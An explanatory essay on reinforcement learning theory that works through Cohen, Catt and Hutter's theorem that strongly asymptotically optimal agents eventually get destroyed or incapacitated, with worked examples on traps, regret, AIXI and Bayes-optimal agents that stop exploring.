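# Must a reinforcement-learning agent that tries everything eventually try a self-destroying action?

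## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies agents that learn by trial and error. The agent acts, its environment responds, and a number called the reward measures how well the agent is doing. The agent isn't given a description of its environment, so it has to divide its time between exploiting, which means taking the actions that have produced the most reward so far, and exploring, which means taking other actions in case they produce more.

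An agent that never tries an action cannot learn from its own experience that the action is bad, but some actions can be tried only once. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot that drives off a cliff and cannot learn from the mistake. People mostly avoid such mistakes without any training examples, thanks to reflexes and upbringing, whereas the algorithms Leike was describing learned about bad states only by visiting them. Video games, which are often used to test those algorithms, hide the problem because a player who loses can start again.

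Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, recount that one of them wondered as a child whether he would fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, but it bothered him that he could never settle the matter and might be missing out on something enormous every day. The three turned this worry into a theorem about agents guaranteed to act optimally in the end, whatever computable world they are in. Given one assumption about the true world, such an agent eventually either gets destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself. Much depends on what "optimal in the end" means in this theorem, and on what counts as trying something.

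### Agents, environments and value

At each time step, the agent picks an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The *history* is the finite record of actions, observations and rewards up to a given time. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, after every history. An *environment* is a rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward after every history and action. In one of Leike's examples, the agent is a robot whose actions are motor movements and data packets sent over a network. Its observations are camera and sensor readings, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached its goal.

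A policy in this sense is fixed from the start, but an agent that follows it can still learn. Because the policy takes the whole history as input, the agent can act one way for the first hundred steps and quite differently afterwards, depending on what it has observed.

Environments are just as general. They never restart, and the next reward may depend on anything that has happened so far. Cohen and colleagues describe an environment that provides no observations and gives a reward of 1 only when the agent outputs "prime" or "composite" and the word correctly describes the number of the current time step. A short program can produce this behaviour, even though no finite list of states could. Their class contains every *computable* environment, meaning every environment whose probabilities some program can calculate to any desired precision.

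The agent's aim is to collect reward over an endless future, and an endless sum of rewards can be infinite. The usual remedy is discounting: the reward at step $k$ gets a weight $\gamma_k$, and the weights have a finite sum. The *value* of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\nu$, given the history $h_{<t}$ before step $t$, is then

$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k r_k \,\Big|\, h_{<t}\right], \qquad \Gamma_t=\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k .$$

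This is a weighted average of the rewards the agent can expect from now on if it follows $\pi$. Dividing by $\Gamma_t$, the total weight still to come, keeps the value between 0 and 1 however old the agent is. Without the division, an agent with weights of $0.9^k$ could get a total of at most about 0.0003 from step 100 onwards. Every policy would then look optimal in the long run, because the values of all policies would shrink towards zero.

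When the weights are powers of a fixed number $\gamma$, the value of a stream of rewards is $(1-\gamma)(r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2 r_{t+2}+\dots)$. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and an agent has a safe action that gives a reward of 1/2 at every step. Always taking that action has value 0.5. Suppose the agent could instead go without reward for a few steps and then receive 1 at every step forever. With six steps of no reward, this alternative has value $0.9^6$, about 0.53, so it is better than the safe action. With seven, its value is about 0.48, so the safe action is better, even though the later reward is certain and permanent.

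The *effective horizon* measures how far ahead such an agent looks in practice. It is the number of steps needed to cover all but a chosen small fraction of the remaining weight. For $\gamma = 0.9$ it is 22 steps if the fraction is a tenth, and 44 if it is a hundredth. Under some other weightings, the horizon grows as the agent ages. With $\gamma_k = 1/(k(k+1))$, for example, an agent at step $t$ places half of its remaining weight on the next $t$ steps. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, allow for agents with growing horizons partly because people also generally become less short-sighted with age.

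### Optimal in the end

$V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t})$ is the highest value that any policy could achieve in environment $\nu$ after the same history. The gap that matters is the difference between this value and the value of the agent's own policy. Lattimore and Hutter proposed two ways for this gap to vanish.

An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment of the class,

$$V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad \text{with probability 1.}$$

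It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if, again in every environment of the class, the gap vanishes on average over time:

$$\frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t}\left[V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<k}) - V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<k})\right] \to 0 \quad \text{with probability 1.}$$

A weakly optimal agent may keep making serious mistakes forever, provided they take up a smaller and smaller share of its time.

Cohen and colleagues illustrate the difference between strong and weak optimality with a two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers. Action 1 pays a reward of 1 with probability 2/3, action 0 pays 1 with probability 1/3, and both otherwise pay nothing. The best policy is always to take action 1, which has value 2/3. In this environment, an agent is strongly optimal if and only if its probability of taking action 1 approaches 1. For weak optimality, it is enough that the share of steps on which the agent takes action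 1 approaches 100 per cent.

Suppose an agent takes action 1 except at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. With $\gamma = 0.9$, its value just before a bad pull is at most $0.1 \times 1/3 + 0.9 \times 2/3$, or 0.633. This leaves a gap of at least 0.033 at every power of two, so the agent does not meet the strong standard. But it makes only 11 bad pulls in the first 1,024 steps, and its average gap over those steps is below 0.004 and falling. Leike uses the same schedule, on a machine whose arms always give rewards of 0 and 1, as an example in which large gaps keep recurring although the total loss grows very slowly.

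In the bandit, a strongly optimal agent that never randomises must at some point give up action 0 altogether, but one that randomises need not. Lattimore and Hutter, who considered only agents that never randomise, wrote that a strongly optimal agent must eventually stop exploring. They also proved that, for any computable discounting, no such agent exists for the class of all deterministic computable environments.

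An agent that randomises can converge on optimal behaviour in the strong sense and still pull the bad lever infinitely often. Suppose it takes action 0 at step $t$ with probability $1/t$, independently each time. The gap at step $t$ is then at most $1/(3t)$, which goes to 0. But the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so with probability 1 the agent takes action 0 infinitely often, although the expected number of times in the first million steps is only about 14. This schedule is good enough for a bandit but not for computable environments in general, where, as Cohen and colleagues point out, it can miss features that appear only once every $2^t$ steps.

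### Why a trapped agent counts as optimal

Both definitions compare the agent with the best policy from its current position. The history in $V^{*}$ is the agent's own, including its mistakes. A *trap* is a situation that the agent cannot leave and in which reward stays low whatever it does. Inside a trap, the best policy does as badly as any other, so the gap is zero and, strangely, the agent counts as optimal under both definitions.

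Leike illustrates this with a pair of environments from earlier work by Hutter. In the first environment, one initial action leads to reward 0 forever and the other leads to reward 1 forever. The second environment is the same with the two actions swapped. The agent can't tell which environment it is in when it makes its first choice, and whatever it chooses is disastrous in one of them. In that environment, the gap between the optimal value and the agent's value is 1 before the choice. From the next step on the gap is 0, because the agent's actions no longer affect the reward. Every policy is therefore strongly asymptotically optimal for this pair of environments, including one whose first action led to reward 0 forever.

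Another common measure, *regret*, gives a very different result. It is the reward the agent has lost compared with following the best policy from the start, and here it grows by 1 at every step forever.

When Lattimore and Hutter introduced the definitions in 2011, they noted that an agent that actively steered itself into an inescapable "hell" would count as optimal under either one. They thought this was probably unavoidable for learning in worlds where mistakes can be permanent. Cohen and colleagues consider the result more substantial because asymptotic optimality is a much weaker guarantee than low regret, yet even it dooms the agent. The same result could also be taken as a reason to distrust the definitions.

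Much of the field assumes there are no traps. The standard setting is a *Markov decision process*, in which the world is always in one of several states and what happens next depends only on the current state and the action. The process is *ergodic* if the agent can reach every state from every other, so that no mistake is permanent. Cohen and colleagues require only that some policy gets the agent from any state to any other. Leike reserves "ergodic" for processes in which every policy eventually does so, and calls the looser condition "weakly communicating". The looser condition is enough to rule out traps, such as a cliff with no way back up.

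### Two senses of "tries everything"

The idea of trying everything infinitely often also appears in the theory of *Q-learning*. This algorithm keeps a table with one entry for each state-action pair. The entry is an estimate of the discounted reward that follows if the agent takes that action in that state and acts as well as possible afterwards. After each step, the algorithm updates only the entry for the pair just visited, moving it part of the way towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the highest entry for the next state.

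According to the usual convergence theorem, given in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the estimates approach the true optimal values with probability 1 if rewards are bounded, the adjustment rates shrink at a suitable speed, and the agent visits every state–action pair infinitely often. The condition on visits is hard to drop because, as *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (2021) makes explicit, the adjustment rates applied to each pair must add up to infinity. No single rate exceeds 1, so finitely many visits cannot produce an infinite sum.

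*Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation* (2023) relies on restarts to supply these visits. The agent learns in episodes that begin from a start state, and every state-action pair has some chance of a visit in every episode, so visits accumulate over episodes. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) assumes ergodicity instead. In both papers, the set-up rather than the learning algorithm returns the agent to a position where it can try again.

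The convergence theorem for Q-learning assumes that the agent tries everything. It doesn't imply that the robot will go over the cliff. If the robot breaks at the bottom, the assumption fails and the theorem no longer applies to that robot. Cohen and colleagues instead assume that the agent is asymptotically optimal and derive that it tries everything. A designer who dislikes this conclusion cannot just leave out the exploration, because the agent would then no longer be asymptotically optimal. The designer has to give up that guarantee or dispute another premise.

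A general environment may have no states to revisit, and a history never occurs twice because it only gets longer. Cohen and colleagues therefore replace states with *contexts*. A context is a set of histories, such as "all those that end with the robot at the edge of the cliff", and the agent can be in the same context many times. Trying a policy means following it for $m$ consecutive steps from such a context, where $m$ can be any finite number. A single action is the case $m = 1$. The claim also covers a plan to drive across town and then over the cliff, whether it takes 20 steps or 20,000.

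The claim covers infinitely many tries of each length $m$, but not following a policy forever, because the agent is free to do something else after each try. The argument therefore applies to a policy that does its damage within a fixed number of steps, but not to one that harms only an agent that never abandons it. The claim also applies only if the context keeps coming up, so an agent that has ended up somewhere without cliffs does not have to look for one.

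Cohen and colleagues conclude that an agent with the guarantee will eventually try self-destruction as long as it stays within reach. One response is to drop the guarantee and let the agent stop exploring once the expected gain no longer justifies the risk, as an agent that maximises expected reward under its own prior beliefs may well do. The other, which Cohen and colleagues develop, is to leave the exploring to a trusted mentor and settle for an agent that in the long run does at least as well as the mentor.

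## The view that a guarantee of eventual optimality forces the agent to try it

The suspicion that an agent with such a guarantee must walk into traps predates the theorem. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) studied an agent that picks an environment at random, weighted by its current belief in each, acts for one effective horizon as if that environment were the true one, and then picks again. They proved that the gap between this agent's value and the best attainable value goes to 0 in expectation. But they warned that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore all the traps, because the traps might contain hidden treasure.

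Leike repeated the warning in his thesis the same year and concluded that an agent either gets stuck in a trap or isn't asymptotically optimal. Aslanides (2016) made the same point in *AIXIJS*, a thesis that Leike helped to supervise, and argued that in an uncertain environment with traps, an agent can be asymptotically optimal only if it is "sufficiently gung-ho" in its exploration to fall into traps eventually.

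Leike and colleagues also gave a small example in which an agent has to keep trying something that is never rewarded. The agent can take a safe action with a reward of 1/2 or a two-step detour with no reward. In the basic world, the detour never leads to a reward. But for every number $k$, the agent must also allow for a world in which the detour becomes the better choice after step $k$. Before step $k$, that world looks the same as the basic one. A failed detour rules out the worlds in which it should already have worked, but infinitely many others remain. An agent with the guarantee therefore has to take the detour infinitely often.

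This agent loses a little reward on each useless detour and then returns to where it started. The remark about hidden treasure applies the same reasoning to places with no way back. Taken literally, the remark is too strong, because an agent that already receives the maximum reward has no need to look for treasure, and an agent stuck in one trap can't explore the others.

Cohen and Hutter (2020) supplied the missing conditions and a proof in the first version of *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, which they later published with Catt as a third author. In a forum post about the paper, Cohen called the result "nothing too surprising" and suggested it to anyone who needed a citation for the claim that exploration is dangerous.

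### A machine with a covered button

As a running example, suppose an agent operates a machine and earns a reward of 1/2 for every step of ordinary work. The machine also has a button under a spring-loaded cover. Lifting the cover takes one step and earns no reward. On the next step, the agent can either press the button, which also earns no reward, or go back to work. Either way, the cover then snaps shut.

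Each press has a 5 per cent chance of breaking the machine permanently, after which the reward is always 0. Otherwise the button does nothing. The agent can see whether the cover is open, and a lamp shows whether the machine is running. The discount factor is 0.9.

The best policy here, with value 0.5, is to work at every step and never press the button. But the agent doesn't know what the button does, and its guarantee has to hold in every computable environment, including those in which pressing the button is the best action.

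### The No Heaven assumption

Cohen and Hutter make one assumption about the true environment, which they write as $\mu$. They call it No Heaven:

$$\limsup_{t\to\infty} V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) < 1 \quad \text{with probability 1.}$$

The limit superior, or lim sup, is the highest level that the value keeps returning to, or coming arbitrarily close to, no matter how much time passes. The assumption is that this level is below 1, the maximum possible value. In plain words, the agent never has a future of near-maximal reward available in the true world. The proof uses the assumption only for the value of the agent's own policy. For a strongly optimal agent, this is equivalent to assuming it for the best attainable value, because the gap between the two values goes to zero and so they have the same lim sup.

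The assumption allows the agent to receive the maximum reward infinitely often. If the reward alternates between 1 and 0, for example, the value with a discount factor of 0.9 never rises above about 0.53. But an unbroken run of 44 steps with reward 1 already gives a value above 0.99 at its start, so a world in which the agent collects longer and longer runs violates the assumption, even if the runs become increasingly rare.

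The machine satisfies the assumption easily, because its value never exceeds 0.5. If ordinary work gave a reward of 1 instead of 1/2, the assumption would fail. The argument for pressing the button would fail too, because no discovery could improve on a reward of 1 at every step.

Cohen and Hutter consider a designer who decides to give the agent near-maximal reward forever and builds it to recognise this decision. Such an agent could stop exploring, but they point out that this would basically amount to freezing its policy. They also note that every asymptotically optimal agent known at the time explores enough to eventually try a self-destroying action, even if the assumption fails. The assumption lets the theorem cover every agent with the guarantee, including those not yet designed.

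### The Try Everything Lemma

Most of the work goes into a lemma about what the agent tries. Let $\alpha$ be the policy of a strongly asymptotically optimal agent, and suppose that the true environment satisfies No Heaven. Take any deterministic computable policy $\pi$, any decidable context $C$ and any number of steps $m$. Then, with probability 1, if the context $C$ occurs infinitely often, the agent follows $\pi$ for $m$ consecutive steps from $C$ infinitely often. In symbols,

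$$P^{\alpha}_{\mu}\Big(\,h_{<t}\in C \text{ infinitely often} \;\Rightarrow\; h_{<t}\in C \text{ and } a_{t+j}=\pi(h_{<t+j}) \text{ for all } 0\le j<m, \text{ infinitely often}\Big)=1 .$$

Here $P^{\alpha}_{\mu}$ is the probability when the agent follows $\alpha$ and the environment responds according to $\mu$. The policy $\pi$ can be any course of action one might specify, even one unrelated to how the agent normally behaves.

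For the machine, let $C$ be "the lamp is on and the cover is closed", let $\pi$ be the policy of lifting the cover if it is closed and pressing the button if the cover is open, and let $m$ be 2. As long as the machine runs, the cover keeps closing again, so $C$ keeps occurring. The lemma therefore implies that either the machine breaks at some point or the agent presses the button infinitely often.

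### The rival world

Now suppose the lemma is false and the agent presses the button exactly 100 times, then never again, although the machine is still running. Cohen and Hutter's proof compares the true world with a second world that the agent has not ruled out. In the second world, the first 100 presses work as they do in the true one, including the 5 per cent chance of a breakdown each time, but the 101st press makes the machine give a reward of 1 at every step forever.

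The general construction is the same. The agent makes a *completed try* when it has followed $\pi$ for $m$ consecutive steps from $C$. The rival environment $\nu^n_m$ gives every observation and reward the same probability as $\mu$ does until the agent makes its $n$-th completed try. From then on every reward is 1, or, as Cohen and Hutter put it, the agent has gone to heaven. The first of these rewards has to come on the step that completes the try, which is possible because the environment receives the agent's action before giving the reward. If heaven began one step later, the rival environment's value just before that action would be only 0.9 for a discount factor of 0.9, and the No Heaven assumption allows the true environment to have a value of 0.95.

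The rival world belongs to the class that the guarantee covers, because a program for it needs only the program for $\mu$ and a counter for completed tries. The counter must recognise the context and check the agent's actions against $\pi$, which is why the lemma requires a decidable context and a computable policy.

The argument then turns on the moments when the agent is one step away from heaven. Let $C^n_m$ be the set of histories that contain exactly $n-1$ completed tries and end with the agent $m-1$ steps into another one. For the 101st press, these are the histories in which the agent has pressed 100 times and has just lifted the cover again. In the rival world, one more step of $\pi$ leads to a reward of 1 forever, so

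$$h_{<t}\in C^n_m \;\Rightarrow\; V^{*}_{\nu^n_m}(h_{<t}) = V^{\pi}_{\nu^n_m}(h_{<t}) = 1 .$$

Suppose that, with positive probability, the agent is in $C^n_m$ infinitely often. In that case, it is one step from heaven each time but never takes that step. If it did, it would have completed $n$ tries, and no later history could contain exactly $n-1$.

The agent sees the same thing in both worlds. In the true world its value stays below 1 by No Heaven, so its value in the rival world should stay below 1 too, while the best attainable value there returns to 1 infinitely often. In the machine example, the agent would miss about half of the possible value every time it lifted the cover and went back to work. The gap between the best attainable value and the agent's value would therefore not go to 0. But the agent is strongly optimal, so the gap must go to 0 with probability 1 in every computable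 environment, including the rival one. The supposition is therefore false, so for every $n$ and $m$, with probability 1, the agent is in $C^n_m$ only finitely often.

This argument does not depend on how plausible the rival world is, because the guarantee has to hold in each environment of the class separately. Suppose one of those environments has a button that does nothing useful for 100 presses and leads to heaven on the 101st. An agent that fails in this environment lacks the guarantee, even though the environment sounds absurd and an engineer would disregard it.

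### What randomising does to the argument

In this proof, the true world and the rival world assign the same probabilities only to histories in which the agent never completes the $n$-th try. Cohen and Hutter argue that because the agent never takes the last step, the two worlds assign the same probabilities to everything it experiences. Their inference needs more care, because an agent that randomises may complete the try in some runs and not in others.

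The difference matters because the value of the agent's policy at step $t$ is an expectation over everything the agent might do later, including finishing the try and going to heaven. Even in a run where the agent never finishes the try, it might have had a high chance at every step of finishing it later. Its value in the rival world might then have stayed close to 1, and there would be no contradiction.

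This can't happen. Let $p_t$ be the probability, given the history before step $t$, that the agent will ever complete the $n$-th try. The two worlds are identical until it does, so $p_t$ is the same in both. They differ only in the rewards that follow, and all rewards lie between 0 and 1. As long as the agent hasn't completed the try,

$$V^{\alpha}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) \;\le\; V^{\alpha}_{\nu^n_m}(h_{<t}) \;\le\; V^{\alpha}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) + p_t .$$

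The last step uses Lévy's zero–one law, a standard theorem of probability. Suppose the full history settles whether an event happens, and an observer recalculates the event's probability as the history grows. With probability 1, the recalculated probability converges to 1 if the event happens and to 0 if it doesn't. So in the runs in which the agent never completes the $n$-th try, $p_t$ goes to 0. The lim sup of the value in the rival world is then no higher than the lim sup of the value in the true world, which is below 1 by No Heaven.

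The contradiction also requires the agent to fail with positive probability in the rival world, as it does in the true one. This holds because the two worlds give the same probability to any set of histories in which the agent never completes the $n$-th try.

A particular agent makes this easier to see. Suppose that the agent works at every step, except that from step 2 onwards it lifts the cover at step $k$ with probability $1/k^2$. Take the rival world in which the first lift of the cover leads straight to heaven. The chance that the agent never lifts the cover is

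$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{4}\right)\left(1-\tfrac{1}{9}\right)\left(1-\tfrac{1}{16}\right)\cdots = \tfrac{1}{2} .$$

So the agent's experiences differ between the two worlds in half of all runs, because in those runs it lifts the cover. But if it hasn't lifted the cover before step $t$, the chance that it ever will is $1/t$. At step 100 that is 1 per cent, so the agent's value in the rival world is at most 0.51, when lifting the cover would give it 1. In the half of runs in which it never lifts the cover, this gap of nearly a half never closes. The guarantee allows such failures only with probability 0, so the agent isn't strongly optimal.

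An agent that instead lifts the cover with probability $1/k$ passes this test, because it lifts the cover infinitely often with probability 1 as long as the machine keeps running. Both agents become less likely to lift the cover over time, but only the first agent's probability falls fast enough to give it a real chance of never lifting the cover again.

### From one step to many

So for any $n$ and $m$, the agent comes within one step of an $n$-th completed try only finitely often. It follows that the agent never stops trying, which Cohen and Hutter prove one step length at a time.

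The proof starts with $m = 1$, which for the machine means lifting the cover. Suppose that the agent lifts the cover exactly 7 times and the machine keeps running. After the 7th lift, the agent is one step away from an 8th whenever the cover is closed and the lamp is on. This happens infinitely often, and the probability that the agent still never makes the 8th lift is 0. The same holds for any other number in place of 7. There are countably many such numbers, and the probability that any of countably many events of probability 0 occurs is also 0. So, with probability 1, the agent lifts the cover infinitely often if the machine keeps running.

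For $m = 2$, we must rule out that the agent keeps lifting the cover forever but eventually stops pressing. Suppose that it presses exactly 100 times. It still lifts the cover infinitely often, so after the 100th press it is infinitely often one step away from a 101st. It would have to fail to press every time, which again has probability 0.

The induction step works the same way. Assume that the agent follows $\pi$ for $m-1$ steps from $C$ infinitely often, and suppose for contradiction that it completes only $n$ tries of length $m$. After the $n$-th completed try, whenever the agent finishes $m-1$ steps, it is in $C^{n+1}_m$, one step short of completing another. It is therefore in $C^{n+1}_m$ infinitely often, which has probability 0. By induction, the lemma holds for every $m$.

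The argument builds up the plan one step at a time because discounting can make a distant heaven worth too little to get the agent started. Suppose that the button is at the far end of a building, so that the agent reaches it only after 19 steps without reward and presses it on the 20th. In the rival world where the next press leads to heaven, setting out for the button has a value of $0.9^{19}$, or about 0.14, while staying at work has a value of 0.5. Even an agent that knew for certain that it was in this rival world would be right to stay at work.

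The lemma still applies to the whole 20-step plan, because the induction uses a different rival world for each stage. In one, the first step towards the button already leads to heaven, so the agent has to keep taking that step. This puts it infinitely often in a position where the second step leads to heaven in another rival world. At each stage the promised reward is only one step away, so it is not discounted over all 20 steps. The agent ends up at the button even though the whole journey would not have been worthwhile in any single world.

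### From trying everything to breaking the machine

The theorem is about events, such as "the machine breaks". An event $E$ is *accessible infinitely often* if there are a computable deterministic policy $\pi^E$, a decidable context $\tau$, a number of steps $k$ and a probability $\varepsilon > 0$ such that $\tau$ occurs infinitely often and following $\pi^E$ for $k$ steps from it would cause $E$ with probability at least $\varepsilon$, independently each time. Otherwise, Cohen and Hutter say that $E$ *becomes inaccessible*.

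In their first theorem, Cohen and Hutter prove that if the true environment satisfies the No Heaven assumption and the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then for any event $E$, with probability 1, $E$ happens or becomes inaccessible. They call the agent incapacitated if its own destruction becomes inaccessible.

Given the lemma, the proof is short. Suppose that $E$ is accessible infinitely often. By the lemma, the agent follows $\pi^E$ for $k$ steps from $\tau$ infinitely often. Some of these tries may overlap, and overlapping tries are not separate chances. But one can choose the first try, then the next one that starts after the first has ended, and so on, and infinitely many remain. Each of them brings about $E$ with probability at least $\varepsilon$, so

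$$P(E \text{ has not happened after } N \text{ non-overlapping tries}) \;\le\; (1-\varepsilon)^N .$$

As $N$ grows, the right-hand side goes to 0. The policy and context that make $E$ accessible may differ between runs, but there are only countably many programs, so the exceptions together still have probability 0.

For the machine, $\varepsilon$ is 0.05. It takes 20 presses on average to break the machine, and after 14 it is more likely to have broken than not. Its chance of surviving 100 presses is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6 per cent. The theorem shows that the machine almost surely stops running after finitely many presses. The lemma seemed to guarantee infinitely many presses on a running machine, but it applies only if the machine keeps running.

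The bound on survival requires each completed try to be dangerous, so "independently" in the definition has to mean both that breakdowns in different tries are unrelated and that the agent can't tell, partway through a try, whether it is a harmful one. Suppose that a second lamp lights up whenever the cover is open and the next press would break the machine. The agent could then lift the cover as often as it liked, press only when the warning lamp stayed dark, and so complete infinitely many tries without harm.

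The lemma itself rules out this loophole. If the agent keeps lifting the cover, the warning lamp lights up on about one lift in 20, so the context "the cover is open and the warning lamp is lit" also occurs infinitely often. Pressing the button is a one-step policy from that context, so the agent has to press it with the lamp lit as well, and the machine breaks the first time it does. The same reasoning applies to longer plans whenever a program can recognise the dangerous positions along the way.

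Suppose that, besides pressing the button, the agent can try to weld the cover shut, which works 5 per cent of the time and leaves the machine running. By the lemma, the agent keeps trying both until either the machine breaks or the weld holds. If the weld holds first, and there is no other way to break the machine, breaking it becomes inaccessible. The theorem allows for this and does not establish which outcome is more likely.

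The theorem holds for any event, not just harmful ones, so the same agent would also eventually find and press a useful button if it lasted long enough. It tries both the useful button and the ruinous one because each might lead to heaven next time.

All of this matters only because at least one agent is strongly optimal for the class of computable environments. Lattimore and Hutter had proved that any such agent must randomise, and in 2019 Cohen, Catt and Hutter had constructed one that does, called Inq. Its chance of exploring at each step depends on how much it expects to learn.

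### Why low regret did not already settle the matter

Researchers have long known that learning agents fall into traps. The usual examples are agents designed for low regret, meaning that their average regret per step shrinks to zero. Their designers normally prove this for ergodic worlds. In a world with traps, such an agent explores as though it could always recover, and eventually takes an action from which it can't.

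One could attribute this to a wrong assumption. These agents had no information that traps were possible, and they no longer have low regret once they are in one. Leike and colleagues point out that traps make worst-case regret grow in proportion to time in general environments. To prove low regret for their own agent, they had to assume that the environment was *recoverable*, which rules out a machine that can break permanently. Roughly, an environment is recoverable if an agent that starts behaving optimally at a late enough step can expect nearly the same value from then on, however badly it behaved before.

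Asymptotic optimality differs on both counts. The class of all computable environments includes worlds full of traps, so the designer has already set out to solve a problem in which mistakes can be permanent. The agent also keeps its guarantee when the machine breaks, because a trapped agent still counts as optimal. It gets destroyed by doing what its standard requires, whereas the destruction of a low-regret agent is a sign that it has failed to meet its standard.

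The low-regret agent also has to hurry, because every step it spends on the wrong action permanently adds to its regret. Strong asymptotic optimality sets no deadline. The agent may take as long and explore as rarely as it likes, provided that the gap between its performance and the optimum eventually vanishes, but it still gets destroyed or incapacitated. Cohen and Hutter write that they know of no other work in which agents of a certain calibre are certain to fall into traps, rather than merely at risk of it.

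They conclude that their theorem partly justifies the common practice of assuming ergodicity, since an agent's prospects without the assumption are so bleak. But they also conclude that the theorem makes results that rely on the assumption less relevant to the real world. Engineers often assume that noise follows a bell curve, and their algorithms tend to perform only slightly worse when real noise doesn't quite do so. An algorithm that assumes ergodicity, however, can fail catastrophically, because the assumption rules out catastrophes.

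Cohen and Hutter also argue that better technology alone won't remove the difficulty. If their result held only for worlds with finitely many states, one might expect the problem to fade as AI advances, as they suggest self-driving car crashes will. But they wanted to understand advanced agents in the real world, which an agent can observe only in part and which no finite list of states captures. Their proof, however, depends on this generality. If an agent knew that every press of the button had the same chances as the last, it could rule out a world that is ordinary for 100 presses and heavenly on the 101st, and after enough presses it could be confident that the button was useless. An agent that has to allow for every computable world can never be confident of that.

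## The view that the agent should be free to stop exploring

In the argument for trying everything, the agent must be guaranteed to do well eventually in every computable world, however far-fetched. One response is that we shouldn't require this guarantee. The agent could instead weigh the possible worlds by how likely it thinks they are, and explore only when it expects to gain from doing so. An agent that does this perfectly is *Bayes-optimal*, meaning it maximises expected reward under its prior beliefs about which environment it is in. Such an agent may stop exploring for good, in which case it lacks the guarantee and the theorem doesn't apply to it.

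The machine with the covered button shows the difference. Suppose the agent knows that a press has a 5 per cent chance of breaking the machine, and it gives probability $q$ to the rival world in which the next press leads to a reward of 1 forever. Staying at work is worth 0.5. Lifting the cover and pressing is worth 0.9 in the rival world, because the agent goes without reward for one step. In the ordinary world, it is worth $0.95 \times 0.81 \times 0.5$, or about 0.385, because the agent loses two steps of pay and might lose everything. Pressing is therefore the better choice only if

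$$0.9\,q + 0.385\,(1-q) > 0.5 ,$$

which requires $q$ to be above about 22 per cent. (This leaves out anything a press might teach the agent about later presses.) A strongly optimal agent has to keep pressing however small $q$ is.

### AIXI

The best-known Bayes-optimal agent is AIXI, which Hutter proposed in 2000. It starts with a *universal prior*, which gives some positive weight to every environment that a program could simulate. In one standard version, an environment $\nu$ gets the weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it. A world that takes ten more bits to describe thus starts with about a thousandth of the weight. After each step, AIXI updates the weights by Bayes' rule, and it chooses its actions so as to maximise the weighted average

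$$V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h_{<t}) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid h_{<t})\, V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) .$$

Here $w(\nu \mid h_{<t})$ is the weight of $\nu$ after the history so far, and $\xi$ is the mixture of all the environments. No computer could do this calculation exactly, so AIXI is an ideal to compare real agents with. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward under the same prior, though some may collect more reward in a particular environment.

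### An agent that gives up

Cohen and colleagues give a small example of a Bayes-optimal agent that stops exploring. It considers far fewer worlds than AIXI does, which makes the sums easy to follow. The agent can take a safe action, which always pays 1/2, or a speculative one, which pays nothing before some unknown step $i$ and pays 1 from then on. The agent gives probability 1/2 to the world in which the speculative action never pays. It gives probability

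$$w(\nu_i) = \frac{1}{2(i+1)(i+2)}$$

to the world $\nu_i$ in which the action pays from step $i$ onwards. That is 1/4 for step 0, 1/12 for step 1, 1/24 for step 2, and so on, and all of these together make up the other half. The discount factor is 0.9.

If the agent never tries the speculative action, its expected value is 0.5. Suppose instead that it tries the action at step 0, keeps taking it if it pays, and otherwise returns to the safe action forever. With probability 1/4 this is worth 1, and with probability 3/4 it is worth $0.9 \times 0.5$, because the agent loses one step of pay. The expected value is

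$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.45 = 0.5875 .$$

So never exploring can't be Bayes-optimal, and trying at once isn't the best plan either. If the agent waits until step 2 to make its single try, the chance that the payoff has begun rises to 3/8, and the plan is worth about 0.627 at step 0.

Now suppose that the agent tries the speculative action at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every world in which the payoff begins at step 100 or earlier. The remaining worlds with a payoff had a combined prior probability of only 1/204, against 1/2 for the world without one. After Bayes' rule, the probability that the action never pays is 102/103. Consider any plan in which the next try comes at some later step $n$. From that step, the plan is worth at most

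$$\tfrac{102}{103} \times 0.45 + \tfrac{1}{103} \times 1 \approx 0.455 ,$$

even if the agent gets the full value of 1 in every world where the action pays at some point. The safe action is worth 0.5, so the agent never tries again.

Waiting doesn't change this, because the safe action gives the same reward in all of these worlds and so provides no evidence about which one is real. The odds against a payoff stay at 102 to 1 for as long as the agent plays safe. The bound also applies well before step 100. After a failure at step $k$, it is $0.45 + 0.55/(k+3)$, which is below 0.5 from step 9 onwards. A Bayes-optimal agent with this prior therefore makes at most ten failed tries in its lifetime.

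Giving up leaves the agent worse off if the reward begins later. If the agent gave up at step 100 and the action is rewarded from step 200, it receives 1/2 forever when it could receive 1. Neither its gap from the best attainable value nor the average of that gap ever closes, so the agent fails both the weak and the strong standard. But by its own beliefs after step 100, such a late reward had less than a 1 per cent chance of existing, and the agent was right not to look for it.

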